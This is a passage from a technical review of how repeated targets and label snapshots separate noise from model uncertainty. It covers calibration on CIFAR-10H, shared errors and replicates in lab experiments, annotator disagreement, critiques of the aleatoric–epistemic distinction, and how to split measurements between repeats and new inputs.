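| Average Brier entropy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average Shannon entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Ahdritz and colleagues therefore consider k-snapshots, each with one input and k independent targets. Their models predict a mixture, which is a distribution over possible label distributions. For the first group of coins, the right mixture gives half its weight to a heads probability of 0.8 and half to 0.2. A model is higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture matches the distribution of true probabilities in every level set. Kth-order calibration is a weaker condition that requires only that the model predict the right distribution of k-snapshots.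 When k = 1, this is ordinary calibration.

Snapshots of size k determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, because the average of pⁱ is the chance that i tosses of the same coin all land heads. Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), contains only p and p², so pairs are enough to estimate its average. The estimate is twice the share of pairs that disagree. In both groups of coins, 32 per cent of pairs disagree, which gives the correct value of 0.64.

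Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is not a polynomial, so groups of a fixed size k generally can't determine its average exactly. Ahdritz and colleagues show that polynomials can approximate it, but halving the permitted error multiplies the k their proof requires by about 2.6. The snapshot predictions must also become exponentially more accurate as k grows. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier entropy for most purposes, since it never differs from Shannon entropy by more than 0.15 for yes-or-no labels.

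Larger snapshots also narrow the intervals for the true probability. For the first group of coins, the 90 per cent interval extends 0.95 on either side of the prediction with only the variance. It extends 0.53 with the fourth moment, which requires four targets per input, and 0.38 with ten targets, close to the true distance of 0.3.

As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches full higher-order calibration. If a model's predicted snapshot distribution is within a distance ε of the right one, its mixture is within

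ε + L/(2√k)

of the true mixture, where L is the number of labels. The distance measures how far one would have to move the predicted probabilities, on average, to turn one mixture into the other, and it is never more than 2. The rate is 1/√k because the share of heads in k tosses is a sample mean. For yes-or-no labels, 100 targets per input bring the second term down to 0.1. With ten labels and 50 targets, it is still 0.71, so the guarantee is weak even for a dataset as heavily labelled as CIFAR-10H.

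### Learning from snapshots

One way to learn a mixture is to train a classifier whose outcomes are whole snapshots, as in the pair models. The number of outcomes grows quickly with the size of the snapshot. If order is ignored, ten labels give 55 possible pairs, 715 possible groups of four and 92,378 possible groups of ten.

Ahdritz and colleagues also propose a simpler procedure that starts from an ordinary trained classifier. It groups inputs that receive similar predictions and collects k labels for each of a sample of inputs in every group. The k labels for each sampled input are converted to label frequencies, such as 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. The collection of these frequencies across a group is the predicted mixture for every input in that group.

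This procedure needs snapshots only for a separate calibration set, but its accuracy guarantees require large samples. The general theorem guarantees an estimate of the average Brier entropy in one group to within 0.1, with 95 per cent probability, from about 74,000 pairs of yes-or-no labels. If disagreements are counted directly, a standard bound gives the same guarantee from about 740 pairs, because counting estimates one number instead of a whole mixture.

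They tried the procedure on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups, defined by the most probable label and its predicted probability. They used half of the images for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the average error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy.

| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 | 93.2% |
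| Epinet | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Snapshots of 1 | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 2 | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 5 | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 10 | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 50 | 0.026 | 91.2% |

Here pairs did no better than the ensemble, which seems to contradict the much better results of the pair models. The likely reason is that this procedure calculates the entropy of each snapshot's label frequencies, which is too low on average when snapshots are small. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 biases a variance estimate in the same way. For the first group of coins, pairs of tosses would give an average Shannon entropy of 0.32 bits instead of 0.72. Larger snapshots therefore improve the results partly by reducing this bias, and pairs could do better than the table shows if the estimate were corrected.

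Ahdritz and colleagues also compared the two ways of learning on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces for which ten people each chose an emotion. With four labels per image, the error was 0.139 for the procedure that starts from an ordinary classifier and 0.355 for training directly on snapshots. Direct training gave slightly more accurate labels, at 81.9 per cent compared with 80.2. The two methods may group the images differently, so their errors are not strictly comparable.

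The estimates also made sense for individual images in CIFAR-10H. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to be closely cropped or show objects from unusual angles, but people could still identify them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were usually blurred or ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about them.

### Averages over a level set and unfamiliar inputs

Even a perfectly calibrated model provides only averages over a level set. In the second group of coins, the average noise variance is 0.16, although the variance is 0.25 for each fair coin and zero for each of the others. Larger snapshots would show that the group contains different kinds of coin, but not which kind a given coin is.

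The split also depends on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose a classifier gives two images the same 85 per cent chance of showing a truck, but puts the remaining probability on a car for one and on a ship for the other. The grouping used for CIFAR-10H would put both images together and count the difference between them as epistemic uncertainty, even if the classifier was right about both.

None of these guarantees covers inputs unlike those used for training or calibration. Johnson and colleagues trained a pair model on 25,000 inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, with two yes-or-no labels each. Around zero, the label probability changed too rapidly for the network to fit, and the pair model's estimate of epistemic variance was correctly large there, while an ensemble's was almost zero. But above x = 3, where the training data had almost no inputs, the pair model was overconfident.

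In tests by Foglia and colleagues, the covariance rose outside the training range, but their theorems do not guarantee this. They argue that a high covariance there is still evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because independent targets at a fixed input have no covariance. A low covariance at an unfamiliar input, however, does not justify confidence in the prediction. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining pair training with a method designed for unfamiliar inputs, as in the pair model that uses an SNGP network.

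## What counts as the same input and an independent repeat

Estimating noise from repeated targets requires that every recorded feature of the input stay fixed from one target to the next, and that the targets be independent draws from the distribution one wants to predict. Two tosses of one coin meet both conditions, but two blood tests from one patient or two labels from one annotator may not. When the conditions fail, the noise estimates can be wrong and still look normal.

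### What has to stay fixed

Suppose a chemist wants to predict the yield of a reaction from its temperature. Eight runs with the thermostat at 60 degrees give yields of 68, 70, 71, 71, 78, 80, 81 and 81 per cent. The chemist then finds in the records that the four runs with the lowest yields used catalyst from supplier A and the other four used catalyst from supplier B.

| Recorded inputs | Mean yield | Sample variance |
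|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 75 | 30.3 |
| Temperature and supplier A | 70 | 2 |
| Temperature and supplier B | 80 | 2 |

Most of the apparent noise was a difference between suppliers, which a model can learn once the supplier is one of its inputs. Both noise estimates are valid, but the larger one applies when the supplier is unknown and the smaller one when it is known.

Adding the supplier as an input reduces epistemic uncertainty here, although extra inputs usually increase it. The estimated variance of the mean falls from 30.3/8, or 3.8, for the overall mean to 2/4, or 0.5, for each supplier's mean. An irrelevant feature would have left the noise variance near 30 and halved the number of runs averaged in each mean, doubling the variance of the mean to about 7.6.

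An extra feature reduces the noise variance on average, but can increase it in particular cases. *JUCAL* gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at 10 million dollars. Given only its size and price, the apartment has almost no chance of selling, so the outcome has little noise. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue might raise the chance to nearly 50 per cent, where the noise variance of a yes-or-no outcome is highest.

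The unrecorded features, by contrast, must be free to vary. If all eight runs had used one drum of catalyst from supplier A, the sample variance would have been about 2, and the chemist would have expected nearly every future yield to fall within 3 points of 70. But if half the future runs used supplier B, those runs would yield around 80. A proper repeat at x therefore draws everything outside x afresh, from the distribution it will have when the model is used. A machine that tossed a coin in exactly the same way every time would always get the same side. Its repeats would show no noise, but they couldn't be used to estimate the noise in tosses by hand.

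Errors in the recorded input act like a hidden variable. Suppose the true temperature typically differs from the thermostat setting by 2 degrees, and each extra degree raises the yield by 0.5 points. These errors add 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance of the yield, which is half the noise variance that remained once the supplier was known. If the true temperature were recorded, it would explain that half. But if the thermostat's error stays the same all day, it will not show up in the spread of eight runs from one day.

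Gruber and colleagues challenge the common view that one can ignore model uncertainty when a network is flexible enough, because that view assumes that all the relevant features are available and measured without error. If the chemist's model receives only the temperature, making it larger will not let it account for which supplier provided the catalyst.

### Is noise only missing information?

If one more feature can remove most of the noise, perhaps enough features would remove all of it. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong that a language model drafted from its author's ideas, makes this argument. Coin flips, dice, thermal noise and turbulence follow deterministic classical laws, so anyone with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could predict them. Only quantum measurements might be truly random, and physicists disagree even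 about those. By this argument, it is a mistake to call a coin toss aleatoric, because the uncertainty comes from the limits of one's model.

Commenters on the post replied that such predictions may be impossible even in principle. One estimated that a forecast of the motion of gas molecules would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if it left out the gravitational effect of moving one electron a tiny distance at the edge of the visible universe. Another pointed out that chaotic systems amplify microscopic quantum randomness, perhaps enough to affect a coin toss. These are good reasons to doubt that all noise is removable, but they do not help determine how much can be removed from a particular dataset, such as the chemist's, where reading a label removed most of it.

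Under the definition used here, uncertainty can be aleatoric even if something outside the model's inputs determines the outcome. The motion of a thumb may determine a coin toss, but for a model that does not receive that motion, the variance of a fair toss, coded as 0 or 1, is still 0.25. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise treat the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to the inputs, the outcomes and the class of models considered.

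*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), an article on risk analysis in engineering, calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Under that definition, the difference between suppliers becomes epistemic as soon as the chemist thinks of checking the records, whereas under the definition based on inputs it stays aleatoric until the supplier becomes an input. The input-based definition is easier to apply to repeated targets because it does not depend on what the modeller has thought of. But it also means that calling uncertainty aleatoric is no reason to stop looking for better inputs. The LessWrong post is right about that, and *JUCAL* avoids the word "irreducible" for much the same reason.

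Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what counts as a single training example. Suppose a hospital records a series of measurements for each patient. If each patient is one example, measuring more often adds inputs to that example, and the uncertainty this removes is aleatoric. If each measurement is its own example, measuring more often adds training data, and *JUCAL* would class the same reduction as epistemic.

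### Errors that repeats share

Suppose a laboratory calibrates an instrument every morning, and the calibration is slightly off. All the readings from that day then contain the same error b as well as independent noise:

yᵢ = μ + b + εᵢ

Across many days, b averages zero and has variance τ². The mean of one day's n readings is ȳ = μ + b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the noise terms. Subtracting it from a single reading gives

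yᵢ − ȳ = εᵢ − ε̄

The shared error b has cancelled, so the sample variance still averages σ², however large b is. The error of the mean does contain b, and its variance is

Var(ȳ) = τ² + σ²/n

More readings on the same day shrink only the last term. In the earlier laboratory test with σ² = 4, suppose the calibration error has variance τ² = 1. After 16 readings, the variance of the mean is 1.25 instead of 0.25. After 400, it is 1.01 instead of 0.01, so the typical error of the mean is about ten times larger than the usual formula σ/√n gives.

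Taking one reading on each of 16 days gives 16 different calibration errors. The variance of the mean falls to (1 + 4)/16, or about 0.31, and the sample variance correctly estimates the total noise variance of 5. If the instrument always reads 3 units too high, however, spreading the readings over days does not help, and only a reference sample or a more accurate instrument will reveal the bias. This bias is harmless if the model has to predict this instrument's readings, because it is then part of μ(x), but if the model has to predict the patient's true level, every repeat comes from the wrong distribution.

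Successive readings can also be too similar because conditions change slowly. If two readings have correlation ρ, half their squared difference, used as an estimate of σ², averages σ²(1 − ρ). With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the estimate averages only 0.4. Spacing out the readings reduces the correlation. If the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, readings 20 steps apart have a correlation of 0.12, and the estimate averages 3.5.

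Waiting too long between readings carries the opposite risk, because the quantity being measured may change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a coin that might be swapped for another between tosses. If the true mean shifts by 3 between two otherwise independent readings, half their squared difference averages 4 + 9/2 = 8.5 instead of 4, so the shift looks like noise.

For methods that train on pairs, a shared error changes the split between the two kinds of uncertainty. If its variance is τ² and it is unrelated to the true mean, the covariance within a level set becomes

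Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var[μ(X)] + τ²

The shared error therefore counts as epistemic. In the wind-tunnel experiment, both targets in each pair came from the same ten-second recording, so any calibration error that lasted through the recording would have been counted as epistemic.

Copied labels cause a similar problem. Suppose all the X-ray scans are ambiguous, but the second doctor copies the first doctor's label 40 per cent of the time. The labels then disagree for 30 per cent of scans instead of 50 per cent. The estimated noise variance is 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the missing 0.10 is counted as epistemic uncertainty. Doctors could copy labels without meaning to, for example if the software shows them the earlier label.

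### Technical repeats and independent replicates

Biologists distinguish technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of one sample, from biological replicates, which are measurements of distinct samples, such as different animals. Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, give an example from genome sequencing. Before sequencing, a laboratory prepares the DNA as a collection of fragments called a library. Sequencing the same library many times reveals the machine's random errors but never an error in the library itself.

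They also simulated measurements of a gene's activity in mouse liver cells. The variance was 1 between animals, 2 between cells from the same animal, and 0.5 between measurements of the same cell, for a total of 3.5. The table shows what these variances imply for four ways of taking 48 measurements. The apparent variance of the mean is the sample variance divided by 48, which would be correct if all the measurements were independent.

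| How the 48 measurements are taken | Average sample variance | Apparent variance of the mean | Actual variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, measured 48 times | 0.5 | 0.010 | 3.01 |
| 48 cells from one animal | 2.5 | 0.052 | 1.05 |
| 4 cells from each of 12 animals | 3.4 | 0.072 | 0.135 |
| One cell from each of 48 animals | 3.5 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The actual variances are for estimates of the average over all mice. Measuring one cell 48 times gives the smallest apparent error and the largest actual error, because all 48 measurements share whatever is unusual about that cell and that mouse.

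The right kind of repeat depends on the model's input. If the input identifies the cell, repeated measurements of that cell correctly estimate the noise variance as 0.5. If the input contains only the mouse strain, each repeat needs a new animal, and the noise variance is 3.5.

In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) consider the labels "biological" and "technical" unhelpful because researchers define them inconsistently. They recommend asking what the conclusion is about and which units received their treatments independently. For example, a researcher could get ten measurements by weighing the brains of five male and five female mice once each, or of one male and one female five times each, but only the first design can show whether males in general have heavier brains. Treatments can also introduce shared errors. If the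 mice in a cage share a water bottle and someone accidentally doubles the dose of a drug in it, all of them get the wrong dose.

This kind of mistake is common. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the effects in their offspring. In 46 per cent, the researchers counted measurements as independent when they were not. Only 22 per cent clearly used the right sample size, and the rest gave too little information to tell. The survey covers one type of biological experiment, so it does not show how common the mistake is in machine-learning datasets.

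If all the measurements come from one mouse, no statistical model can estimate the variation between mice from them. With several mice, reweighting the measurements sometimes helps. *Replicates and repeats* (Bell, 2016) describes an experiment with seven measurements from three mice, five of them from the same mouse. That mouse dominated the average, and the apparent effect was no longer statistically significant once each mouse had equal weight. A network trained on every measurement as a separate example would also give that mouse too much weight.

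### Why annotators disagree

With human labels, it is often unclear what distribution the repeats come from. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as measurement with three sources of error. An item may be so unclear that it misleads even careful annotators. An annotator may have a lasting tendency, such as rejecting a true claim about vitamin D because they lack medical knowledge. Someone who is tired or distracted may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

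Asking the same annotator to label an item again shows only the errors that vary between occasions, provided the annotator does not remember the first answer. Asking a different annotator also shows differences between people. Neither method reveals a mistake that every annotator makes about the item, because that mistake cancels when we compare their labels, as the calibration error b did.

Suppose 7 of 10 people label a photograph as a cat and 3 as a dog. The same labels can mean three different things.

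The annotators may disagree because some are mistaken about a question with one correct answer. If each annotator is independently right 70 per cent of the time, and cats and dogs are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the animal is a cat is 97 per cent. More labels would soon remove nearly all doubt about the animal, so this uncertainty is epistemic. The next label would still have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so it remains noisy. A model that has to identify the animal should therefore not give "cat" a probability of 70 per cent just because 70 per cent of the annotators chose it.

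This calculation requires annotators who know something about the answer and make independent mistakes. Otherwise, the labels only show how people guess. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A hundred people who speak no Swahili might split evenly, which would give a noise variance of 0.25 although the word's meaning is fixed. If the word reminded them all of the same English word, they might agree on a wrong answer, and the variance would be zero.

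The photograph may instead be too blurred to show which animal it is. More annotators would then only give a more precise estimate of the 70 per cent, while a sharper photograph could settle the question. Text can also be ambiguous, as in Chew and colleagues' example of a sentence about "a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Disagreement here shows what the input leaves undecided, so a model should preserve it.

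People may also have different opinions. This is unlikely for cats and dogs, but if the question were whether a comment is offensive, each person might have a settled answer, and no answer need be correct for everyone. Keeping only the majority label would then erase the minority's view. If the model's input included who was answering, it could predict the individual answers, which would explain most of the apparent noise, as recording the supplier did for the chemist.

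Asking the same ten people again helps to tell these cases apart. If they all repeat their earlier answers, the whole variance of 0.21 comes from differences between people. If every answer is instead an independent choice with a 70 per cent chance of being "cat", each person has a 42 per cent chance of changing their answer. Consistent disagreement can reflect a lasting mistake rather than a difference of opinion, as with the annotator who kept rejecting the claim about vitamin D. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, or at least a judgement about whether the question has a correct answer.

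Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether a task behaves as though it has one correct answer for everyone or different correct answers for different people. The result can help researchers decide whether to merge the labels, model individual annotators, or predict the distribution of labels. Predicting that distribution, as in the CIFAR-10H experiments, makes sense in all three cases, but the share of people who choose a label is not always the probability that the label is correct.

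### Should the distinction be replaced?

Two papers from 2025 criticise the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that researchers use contradictory definitions. One of its examples works like the trick coin, where a learner knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. *JUCAL* replies that this state and complete ignorance of the coin's bias should both count as very high epistemic uncertainty, and that it rarely matters which is higher.

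Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error from a model of the wrong form. When a straight line fits a curve badly, some call the remaining error aleatoric because more data would not reduce it for that model, while others call it epistemic because a better model would. *JUCAL* argues that the conflict disappears if the model is flexible enough. This only partly resolves the problem, because networks often fail to learn functions they could represent. Repeated targets can separate the misfit from the noise, whatever the two are called.

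The third argument concerns chatbots. A user may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, but the release date varies by country. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56 per cent of the test questions in a standard collection of Google searches are ambiguous in this way. Given only the question, the uncertainty about the answer seems aleatoric, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. One can object that the user's answer changes the input, just as recording the supplier did. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this objection and find it equally reasonable to call the uncertainty epistemic, because the chatbot can obtain the information.

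The reply keeps the definition consistent, but it does not help the chatbot decide whether to ask. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore propose research on detecting missing details and unclear tasks, choosing good follow-up questions, and explaining the remaining uncertainty in words, all problems that repeated targets were never meant to solve. They also accept that the traditional terms are still useful for training models and choosing which data to collect, as long as researchers define them. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a related ICLR blog post, similarly recommends keeping the two terms but choosing uncertainty estimates to suit each task.

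*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, goes further and recommends replacing the distinction. Its main objection is that two terms cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. Researchers want to know how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how accurate the predictions are, and how widely real outcomes vary.

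Their alternative starts with a decision and a loss function that measures how bad each mistake is. A model's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the model's predictions. The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, with unlimited further data. It depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the data are collected. In the three-input example, a method that can fit only straight lines would never remove the misfit, so part of its lasting uncertainty would come from its own limitations. A more flexible method could remove that part. The noise variance measured from repeats would be the same for both methods.

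Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it more useful to estimate how much a specific amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. In the earlier example with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, four repeats reduce the total variance from 5 to 4.5, which helps someone decide whether four more measurements are worth making. But such estimates usually rely on the model's own forecast of the new data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues also insist on testing models against outside observations.

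Repeated targets can supply part of that test. The framework separates the spread of real outcomes, which it calls data dispersion, from the model's uncertainty. For squared error, the dispersion at x is the noise variance σ²(x), which we can measure directly from repeats. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the terminology and to models' estimates of their own uncertainty, and much less to noise measured from real repeats. The measured value still depends on what the decision-maker knows. For the chemist, the dispersion is about 30 before reading the label on the drum and about 2 afterwards.

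## Measuring again or measuring somewhere new

A repeat helps estimate how noisy the target is at one input, but it uses a measurement that could have gone to a new input to help estimate how the mean changes across inputs. How to divide a fixed number of measurements depends mainly on what one wants to estimate.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a clinic wants to know the average level of a substance in its patients' blood. The true levels vary between patients with a variance of 1, and the test has a noise variance of 4. If the clinic tests m patients n times each, the error variance of the overall average is

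1/m + 4/(mn)

The second term depends only on the total number of tests, so with 100 tests it is always 0.04. The first term shrinks as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | Tests per patient | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.14 |

Testing each patient once gives the most accurate average, but it shows only the total variance of 5, not how much of it is noise. Testing 50 patients twice loses little accuracy and estimates the noise variance to within about 20 per cent. Testing 90 patients and repeating the test for ten of them loses even less accuracy, with an error variance of 0.053, but the noise estimate is typically off by about 45 per cent.

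Repeats are more worthwhile when new inputs are expensive. Suppose recruiting a patient costs as much as four tests, and the clinic can afford the equivalent of 200 tests. It could test 40 patients once, with an error variance of 0.125, or 25 patients four times each, with an error variance of 0.08. In general, the best number of tests per patient is the square root of c × r, where c is the cost of recruiting a patient, measured in tests, and r is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance between patients (4/1 here).

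The calculation changes if the inputs are fixed in advance. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate the means at two given inputs, where the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 3, and can make 40 measurements.

| Measurements at the quiet input | Measurements at the noisy input | Error variance, quiet | Error variance, noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
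| 4 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

One more measurement reduces an error variance of σ²/n by about σ²/n². At the best split, this reduction is the same at both inputs, so n must be proportional to the standard deviation σ. Splitting in proportion to the variance, as in the last row, gives the noisy input too many measurements. That split would be best only if the aim were to minimize the larger of the two error variances.

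The experimenter needs only a rough estimate of the noise levels to use this rule. Someone who thought the larger standard deviation was 2 instead of 3 would split the measurements about 13 and 27, and the total would still be only 0.41. A few initial repeats at each input can therefore be worthwhile even though they measure the noise imprecisely.

### Modelling the mean and the noise

True means at nearby inputs are usually similar, so a measurement at one input also helps estimate the means at its neighbours. A Gaussian process uses this similarity, but the standard version assumes the same noise variance everywhere. Two extensions, stochastic kriging and heteroscedastic Gaussian processes, let the noise variance differ between inputs.

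Kriging is another name for Gaussian process regression. Stochastic kriging, which Ankenman, Nelson and Staum introduced in 2010, is the method mentioned earlier that needs repeats at every input. One Gaussian process models the sample means, treating the noise variance of each as s²/n. A second, fitted separately, models the sample variances to predict the noise at unmeasured inputs.

A heteroscedastic Gaussian process also has one model for the mean and another for the noise, usually for the logarithm of its variance, but it does not need repeats. It infers the noise level at each input from the data. The first version, from 1998, did this by random sampling, and Binois and colleagues calculate that the computation for each sample drawn grew with the fourth power of the number of observations. Their version fits the mean and the noise together by maximising a single likelihood. Each distinct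 input has its own noise level, which the Gaussian process for the noise smooths towards the levels at neighbouring inputs. It smooths less at inputs with more repeats. This method is faster, but it gives a single best estimate of the noise instead of a full posterior.

The computation needed for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of data points, so both methods group repeats to reduce it. For 2,500 observations at 25 inputs, grouping shrinks the matrix the fit must invert from 2,500 rows to 25, which cuts the computation for the inversion by a factor of about a million.

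### Twenty-five inputs or 2,500

In *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators*, Binois, Fadikar and Stevens (2024) compared the two extremes on a simulated epidemic. The simulator moves people at random from susceptible to infected to recovered, so two runs with the same settings give different results. The researchers varied one setting. One dataset had 100 runs at each of 25 values, and the other had one run at each of 2,500 values. For reference, they also ran the simulator 10,000 times at each of 51 values.

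| Model | Fitting time, 25 inputs × 100 repeats | Fitting time, 2,500 distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.08 seconds | 20.2 seconds |
| Heteroscedastic noise | 0.093 seconds | 396 seconds |

The fitted models differed only slightly between the two datasets. A model with constant noise was enough to estimate the mean, and the heteroscedastic model also captured how the noise changed. Repeats gave better noise estimates at the left end of the range, although the estimates without repeats were roughly right. The time saved was less than the cube rule implies, probably because inverting a 25-row matrix is so fast that other steps take up most of the run time.

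Sample variances were visibly imprecise even with 100 repeats. The prediction intervals had the wrong shape with both datasets, because the models assumed Gaussian noise but the simulated outcomes were skewed.

This example favours repeats because it has one input variable and a smooth mean, so 25 inputs leave no important gaps. A curve with sharp local features, or a problem with many input variables, would need far more distinct inputs.

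### A rule for the next measurement

Experimenters who measure one target at a time can adjust the balance between repeating inputs and trying new ones as they learn. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019) propose choosing each measurement to reduce the epistemic variance, averaged over all inputs, as much as possible. They leave the noise variance out of this average because no choice of measurements can change it.

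For a Gaussian process with known settings, one can calculate the reduction before measuring, because the epistemic variance does not depend on the observed targets. Let u(x) be the current epistemic variance at x, and let c(x, x′) be the covariance between the true means at x and x′, given the data so far. Written without matrices, the total reduction from one more measurement at x is

∫ c(x, x′)² dx′ / (u(x) + σ²(x))

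The numerator is large when measuring at x gives information about many other inputs whose means are still uncertain. The noise variance in the denominator makes a noisy measurement less useful. The same formula covers repeats and new inputs, so the rule is to compare the best repeat with the best new input.

Suppose there are only two inputs, with unrelated true means that each have a prior variance of 1. The integral becomes a sum, and the reduction at either input is u²/(u + σ²). The first input has a noise variance of 4, and four measurements have reduced its epistemic variance to 0.5. A fifth would reduce it by 0.25/4.5, or about 0.056. Nobody has measured the second input, so one measurement there would reduce its epistemic variance by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.2 if its noise variance is also 4. Measuring the first input again is better only if the second has a noise variance above 17.

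Binois and colleagues derive a similar threshold for the general case and prove that a repeat is best if the noise variance exceeds this threshold at every possible new input. They illustrate this with five measured inputs and two possible noise curves, which agree at those five inputs but differ in between. The best next measurement is a repeat at the second input if the noise follows the higher curve, and a new input if it follows the lower one.

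Choosing only the best next measurement undervalues new inputs because it ignores the option to measure there again later. It can also favor a new input when a few repeats first would have been better. The researchers therefore look several steps ahead. They compare plans that each include one new input, either immediately or after some repeats, and take the first step of the best plan. Looking further ahead tends to produce more repeats.

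They tested this on several simulations. The first was a curve with one input variable and a noise variance that ranged from 0.01 to about 4.4. With 500 measurements, one of the two most accurate designs used only 60 distinct inputs, and some of the noisiest were measured about 30 times each.

A larger test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, with about 200 measurements allowed for each. Choosing measurements one at a time with a heteroscedastic model predicted the mean best. But a simpler design, with 40 evenly spaced inputs and a random number of repeats at each, estimated the noise better. This is because the one-at-a-time rule selects measurements to improve the estimate of the mean, so learning about the noise counts only as far as it helps with that. With a constant-noise model, choosing one at a time was not significantly better than an even grid.

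Different designs worked best in the two realistic simulations. In an epidemic model with two input variables, repeating measurements barely changed the accuracy of the predicted mean, but designs with more repeats gave better joint predictions of the mean and variance and reduced computing time from 812 seconds to about 270. In a simulation of a company's inventory, where the noise was smaller relative to the signal, designs with more new inputs did better. Forcing an average of five measurements per input left too much unexplored. A version that adjusted how far it looked ahead eventually matched the best fixed setting, with an average of 1,086 distinct inputs among 2,000 measurements.

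These results suggest that moderate repetition often reduces accuracy very little and saves a lot of computation, but no fixed ratio of repeats to new inputs is reliable. The results also depend on a reasonable early estimate of the noise, because the rule compares the options as if the current estimate were correct.

Where to repeat measurements also depends on the aim. In the 2024 study, Binois and colleagues used a related procedure to find where an epidemic curve crossed 0.5. It concentrated the repeats on both sides of the crossing, whereas a procedure for learning the whole curve spread about 900 measurements over about 120 inputs.

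### The cost of chasing total uncertainty

A simpler learner might always measure where its total uncertainty is highest. This wastes measurements because noise can keep total uncertainty high at an input whose mean is already well known. The two inputs from before have noise standard deviations of 1 and 3, and we now give both true means a prior variance of 1. The table shows where three learners would make 40 measurements and how much epistemic variance would remain at the two inputs combined.

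| The learner measures where it finds | Quiet input | Noisy input | Remaining epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total variance | 0 | 40 | 1.18 |
| The highest epistemic variance | 4 | 36 | 0.40 |
| The largest reduction in epistemic variance | 12 | 28 | 0.32 |

The total variance at the noisy input cannot fall below 9, while at the quiet input it starts at 2. The first learner therefore never measures the quiet input, where a single measurement would halve the epistemic variance.

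Choosing by epistemic variance avoids this problem but still takes too many measurements at the noisy input, because it doesn't account for how little each one reduces epistemic uncertainty. The third learner accounts for both the epistemic variance and the noise. Its advantage over the second is much smaller than the second's advantage over the first, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters more here than the exact rule. But the separation has to be accurate, because if a model counts noise as epistemic uncertainty, the second learner will behave like the first.

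### Labelling again or labelling something new

The same choice arises when people label data for a classifier. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) defines relabelling as collecting more labels for examples that already have one, to reduce noise or correct errors.

Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, found that choosing the images a classifier was least sure of worked better than choosing at random when the labels were correct, but worse when a moderate share were wrong. The simulated annotators were equally unreliable on every image, so this problem is different from chasing noise. Forhad and Shi attribute it to the strong influence that uncertain images have on the boundary between classes, which makes wrong labels on those images more damaging.

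They propose using part of the budget for relabelling, 20 per cent in an initial experiment. The method selects images that are close to the boundary or have labels that conflict with those of similar images. In one test, simulated annotators confused similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70.1 per cent when the whole budget went to new images, 74.2 per cent with random relabelling and 84.9 per cent with the new method. ActiveLab, an existing method, reached 83.7 per cent and had been slightly ahead at round 35. When only 10 per cent of labels were wrong, the relabelling methods performed similarly.

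The benefit of relabelling depends on finding the wrong labels. If annotators err 30 per cent of the time and a new label replaces the old one, relabelling a random image leaves its chance of being wrong at 30 per cent. If the method can find a group in which 60 per cent of the labels are wrong, relabelling lowers that share to 30 per cent. People may repeat their mistakes, so Forhad and Shi are too optimistic when they argue that repeated relabelling by the same annotator is guaranteed to reduce errors. Replacing the old label also discards the disagreement between labels that one needs to estimate the noise.

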